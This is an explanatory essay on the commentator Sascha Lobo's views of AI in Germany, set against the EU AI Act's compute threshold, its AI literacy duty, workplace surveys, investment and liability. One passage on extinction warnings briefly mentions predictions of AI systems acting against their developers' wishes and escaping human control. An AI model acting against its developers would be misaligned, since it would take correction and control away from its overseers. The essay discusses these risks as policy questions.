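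Better training methods have since widened this gap. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace has held, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2023 takes about 4 × 10^23 in December 2026. Even at the slow end of their range, a halving every fourteen months, it takes less than 2 × 10^24. Models small enough to run on a good laptop now beat the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. Many models also give better answers when they compute for longer on a question, and a count of training operations leaves out that computation.

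In 2026, the number of training operations is a poor measure of what a model can do, except when comparing models of about the same age. A model far below the AI Act's threshold can now be as capable as those the negotiators had in mind, while growing budgets push more and more models over it, including some far less capable than the best. Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the threshold by June 2025, and it estimates that Mistral crossed it in 2024 with Mistral Large 2.

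The Act leaves some room to correct this. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as its abilities or its number of business users, and it can change the threshold itself. An opponent of tight rules might want to replace the threshold with a test of what a model can do. That would track the danger better, but developers would have to run the test before they knew whether the strict duties applied to them. This might cost a small developer more than the current calculation, which only requires multiplying three numbers.

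## What Lobo wants Germany and the EU to do

Lobo mostly wants Germans to talk about their fears of AI, learn to use it and believe that it can improve their lives. He asks much less of lawmakers, and in vaguer terms. He has not proposed a better test for powerful models or new wording for any article of the AI Act.

### Fear, training and a story of progress

In 2023 bidt asked Lobo how Germany could take away people's fear of AI. He said it would take perseverance, constant communication and education, and that people should discuss their fears openly instead of ignoring them. He also warned of powerful opponents worldwide. Some reject AI as the end of the world, and others see it as a way to gain an advantage over Europe.

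In German education, Lobo said, highly educated people who already know the technology have good access to AI, but people who do not think about digital education every day are left with very little. He wanted new courses for the vast majority of workers, partly to relieve the shortage of skilled staff and partly to keep AI's social effects from getting worse. He did not know what form they should take, but mentioned an adult education centre for AI, professional courses and further training as possibilities.

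Lobo wanted a story of progress about AI like the one West Germans told themselves during the "economic miracle" of the 1950s and early 1960s. Output grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s, and many families bought their first car or refrigerator during the boom. He wanted the AI story to come "from below", by which he meant not from politics or corporations. He thought anyone could start it, for example a mid-sized firm, a start-up founder, some students or a researcher.

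Lobo did not say why he left out politicians and corporations. The most likely reason is trust, since many people would see a minister's success story as campaigning and a large company's as advertising. A small-town machine-tool maker that used AI to win back lost orders might convince its neighbours more easily. But Lobo also said that "a simple PR story" might be enough to bring the narrative to life, and large companies are better than students at producing those.

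### The "AI jolt"

Lobo turned to the workplace in his 2024 talk at the Orgatec trade fair. The talk's title said that Germany needed an "AI jolt", a phrase that recalls a famous 1997 speech in which Roman Herzog, then Germany's president, said that a jolt had to go through the country.

Two agencies that sell Lobo's lectures published accounts of the talk. Weinand (2024), in *Afraid of AI?*, reports that he took employees' fear of losing their jobs to AI seriously because it could slow down projects. Leading Minds' *AI instead of a civil servant mentality* adds that employees also worried about whether they would understand the technology at all, and quotes him as saying, "We have to address the fear." He wanted companies, institutions and society to address it together. He also called for more courage and entrepreneurship, and joked about articles that were still rating the best fax machines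 in 2024.

Lobo argued that money and size are not enough. He pointed out that Google had spent enormous sums on AI and hired Nobel laureates, but the much smaller OpenAI then released ChatGPT. The example is less encouraging for a German start-up than it sounds, because Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

Lobo also argued that AI works only if people change their habits, and that people like sharing data. Members of Weight Watchers, for example, can photograph a meal instead of counting its calories. Leading Minds reports that he considered this openness crucial for the digital transformation. But it only partly addresses the concerns behind data protection law, because someone who photographs lunch for a diet app has not agreed to let an employer or a health insurer see the picture.

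### What changed in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025, Lobo was placing more responsibility for learning on individuals. He told Hort that people must develop AI literacy "by starting to research and educate themselves", while companies and their employees work out together how AI changes their work. He also wanted Germans to be less perfectionist and "learn to fail forward". This advice cannot replace the courses he called for in 2023, because the people he worried about then are the least likely to teach themselves.

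Lobo has become much more pessimistic about jobs. In 2023 he expected that some people might have less work. In the autumn of 2026, WinFuture reports, he said on the podcast with Ronzheimer that unemployment could reach 30% if the transformation failed, roughly Germany's rate at the bottom of the Depression in 1932. The report gives no calculation behind the figure. Lobo did not expect a general wave of layoffs but thought well-paid jobs would become rarer.

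His diagnosis has also broadened. He now praises German AI research, ranking parts of it among the three best in the world, but blames the country for failing to make money from it. He says skilled people leave and successful founders face hostility. The conversation also covered the growing power of American technology companies, but WinFuture mentions no proposal from him for reducing Germany's dependence on them.

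Lobo has become more impatient with the debate about AI's dangers than with the fears themselves. Kugler (2026) interviewed him on 7 October, after a month of alarming headlines, for *Sascha Lobo über Gefahr durch KI*. He called the discussion "overheated" and compared it to earlier arguments about video games and social media. In his view, people were mixing up whether AI will act on its own, whether it threatens humanity's survival and whether malicious people can misuse it.

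Lobo has been concerned about misuse since at least 2021. After hackers paralysed the district administration of Anhalt-Bitterfeld that year, he warned that digital disasters would become "almost normality", according to the insurer ERGO. The headline of the 2026 interview quotes him as saying that new points of attack are appearing everywhere, which suggests that he still takes this danger seriously.

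### Whether fear holds Germany back

Fear probably slows the use of AI in some workplaces, but surveys suggest that other obstacles matter more. In late 2023 the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations where ChatGPT could save time. Employers' restrictions and a need for training often kept people from using it, while few mentioned a fear of becoming dependent on it or redundant. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office asked companies that had considered AI but did not use it why they didn't. The most common reason was lack of knowledge (71%), followed by uncertainty about the legal consequences (58%) and data protection concerns (53%).

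The German figures support Lobo's calls for training and lighter regulation better than his emphasis on fear. People may not like to admit fear in a questionnaire, and a manager's worry about legal consequences is also a kind of fear. But clearer rules might remove that worry, while an open conversation would do little about it.

Germany is also not especially slow to adopt AI by European standards. About 26% of its companies used AI in 2025, compared with an EU average of 20%. Most Europeans seem to like AI and still want rules for it: in a Eurobarometer survey from spring 2024, 62% of EU citizens had a positive view of robots and AI at work, and 84% thought these technologies needed careful management.

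Some fear may also be justified. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies.

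Others share Lobo's doubts about such warnings. In *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*, Sander (2026) calls the talk of extinction ridiculous and sees a much more immediate threat. *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* (Lagozinski, 2026) reports that experts suspected motives other than altruism when AI companies themselves asked for slower development. Lobo and Ronzheimer also discussed whether economic interests lay behind AI pioneers' warnings.

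This suspicion is reasonable when a company warns about its own product, because the warning also advertises the product's power. It does not fit Coxon well, because he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. A speaker's motives also do not determine whether the danger is real.

Lobo's distinctions are useful for policy, because a hospital needs protection from hackers whether or not AI escapes human control. But the dangers overlap, since most predictions of extinction involve AI systems acting against their developers' wishes or people using AI to build weapons. Someone who rejects those predictions still has to say which safety tests powerful models need, and Lobo has not done so in any known statement.

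### Training and the AI literacy duty

The AI Act already addresses training in Article 4, which in its 2024 wording requires companies that develop or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff have enough AI literacy. How much employees need depends on what they already know and how they use the system. A recruiter who relies on software to rank applicants needs to know how the ranking can go wrong, while a colleague who uses a chatbot to polish emails needs to know much less. The duty began to apply on 2 February 2025, less than three weeks after Lobo's interview with Hort.

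In November 2025 the Commission proposed softening this rule in the Digital Omnibus. Companies would no longer have a binding duty to train their staff. Instead, member states and the Commission would encourage them to do so. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this encouragement should add to the duty, not replace it. Companies should check the Act as amended in 2026, which may require less of them than the 2024 wording.

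Lobo's idea of AI training differs in purpose from the Act's. A footnote to the Kuka interview defines AI literacy as understanding AI and using it effectively. The Act's definition also includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harms, and it extends to people affected by AI systems, such as job applicants. But Article 4 covers only staff and others who work with AI on a company's behalf. It does not cover pensioners or unemployed people, who were among those Lobo's 2023 proposal was meant to reach. His proposal therefore asks for broader training than the Act requires, although he never presents it as a demand for regulation.

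It is less certain that training reduces social harm. In a later study, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 83% of Danish workers used AI chatbots when their employers encouraged it, compared with 47% when they did not, and that encouragement narrowed the gaps between groups of workers. Employers who encourage AI use may already have staff who are keen on it, so encouragement probably does not explain the whole difference. The economists also found almost no effect on pay or working hours up to 2024. The systems studied were much weaker than today's, but the results suggest that training can get more people using AI without necessarily giving them a share of the profits.

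Training cannot fix some harms. An applicant who understands AI may know to ask why a program rejected her, but only the employer and the developer can correct a faulty ranking. If well-paid jobs become rarer, as Lobo expects, better-trained workers will still compete for fewer of them.

### A change of attitude and the money it needs

Lobo ended the bidt interview by saying that with a new economic miracle in AI, "everything will fall into place without anyone having to do anything". The interviewer replied that this sounded like the "word for Sunday", a short religious address on German television. Lobo probably did not mean the remark literally, and he has never said that Germany can do without public investment. But his proposals mention no public budget, so it matters whether a new attitude could achieve most of what he wants without public money.

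The original economic miracle suggests that it could not. West Germans became optimistic while their incomes were rising, and policy helped to raise them. The currency reform of 1948 put goods back in the shops, American aid paid for imports, and a housing law of 1950 set a target of 1.8 million homes built with public support. In Lobo's favour, Ludwig Erhard, who ran economic policy, abolished many price controls at the same time as the currency reform, and most historians think this helped the recovery.

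BioNTech is a more recent example of progress "from below". Scientists founded the company in Mainz, and it developed one of the first Covid vaccines with the American firm Pfizer. The federal government supported that work with up to €375 million.

Lobo has also recently criticised how wealthy Germans invest. According to WinFuture, he said they put 97% of their capital into property rather than riskier technology. That figure cannot be right for all their wealth, since much of it is in companies and shares, but German start-ups do struggle to raise large sums at home. Deutschlandfunk's *Rettet der KI-Boom Deutschlands Wirtschaft?* (2026) reports that the government held an investment summit in October 2026 to attract more private money. Deutschlandfunk's *KI* (2026) concludes that it is not too late for Germany, but that Europe must rethink its approach and invest to keep up.

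A two-day training course at €300 a head for 30 million workers would cost €9 billion, not counting lost working time. Companies might pay for their own staff, but someone else would have to pay for people without an employer.

### What he would remove and what he leaves open

Lobo wants to ease the burden that data protection law and European digital policy place on young companies, but he has not named a provision he would repeal. His criticism has apparently sharpened since he told Hort that Europe needed "some form of regulation". In WinFuture's paraphrase, he now says that lawmakers partly treat regulation as a product in its own right and have put obstacles in young companies' way on purpose. The AI Act is poor evidence of a deliberate effort to hinder them, since it sets lower maximum fines for small companies and gives them priority in regulatory sandboxes.

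Lobo mostly wants to add education, experimentation and private capital. He cites China as a model for schools and says that AI has been compulsory in high schools there since 2018. This is an overstatement, because the curriculum China introduced around then offered an introduction to AI mainly as an elective module. Beijing made at least eight hours a year compulsory only in 2025.

A German expert commission on competition and AI, the Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, makes far more detailed recommendations in its *Abschlussbericht*, including simpler data protection, lower energy costs, larger investment funds and smarter public procurement. The commission also recommends promoting open-source software to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, and it wants the EU to enforce the Digital Markets Act, its law against unfair practices by the largest platforms. Lobo could support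 most of this list, but enforcing the Digital Markets Act means applying European digital policy more firmly, and his general complaint about that policy doesn't show whether he would agree.

He has also not said who should supervise AI. The German government's bill gives most of this task to the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, while the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models. The omission is surprising in a programme meant to encourage experiments, because a start-up might gain more from one competent authority that answers questions quickly than from the repeal of a few duties.

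Liability is missing too, although "failing forward" raises the question of who pays for the failures. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability law. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for software that injures people or damages their property. It does not cover an applicant who is turned down for a job because of a faulty ranking. She would have to rely on data protection law, which Lobo wants to loosen, or on discrimination law, which helps only if the ranking disadvantaged her because of, for example, her age or sex.
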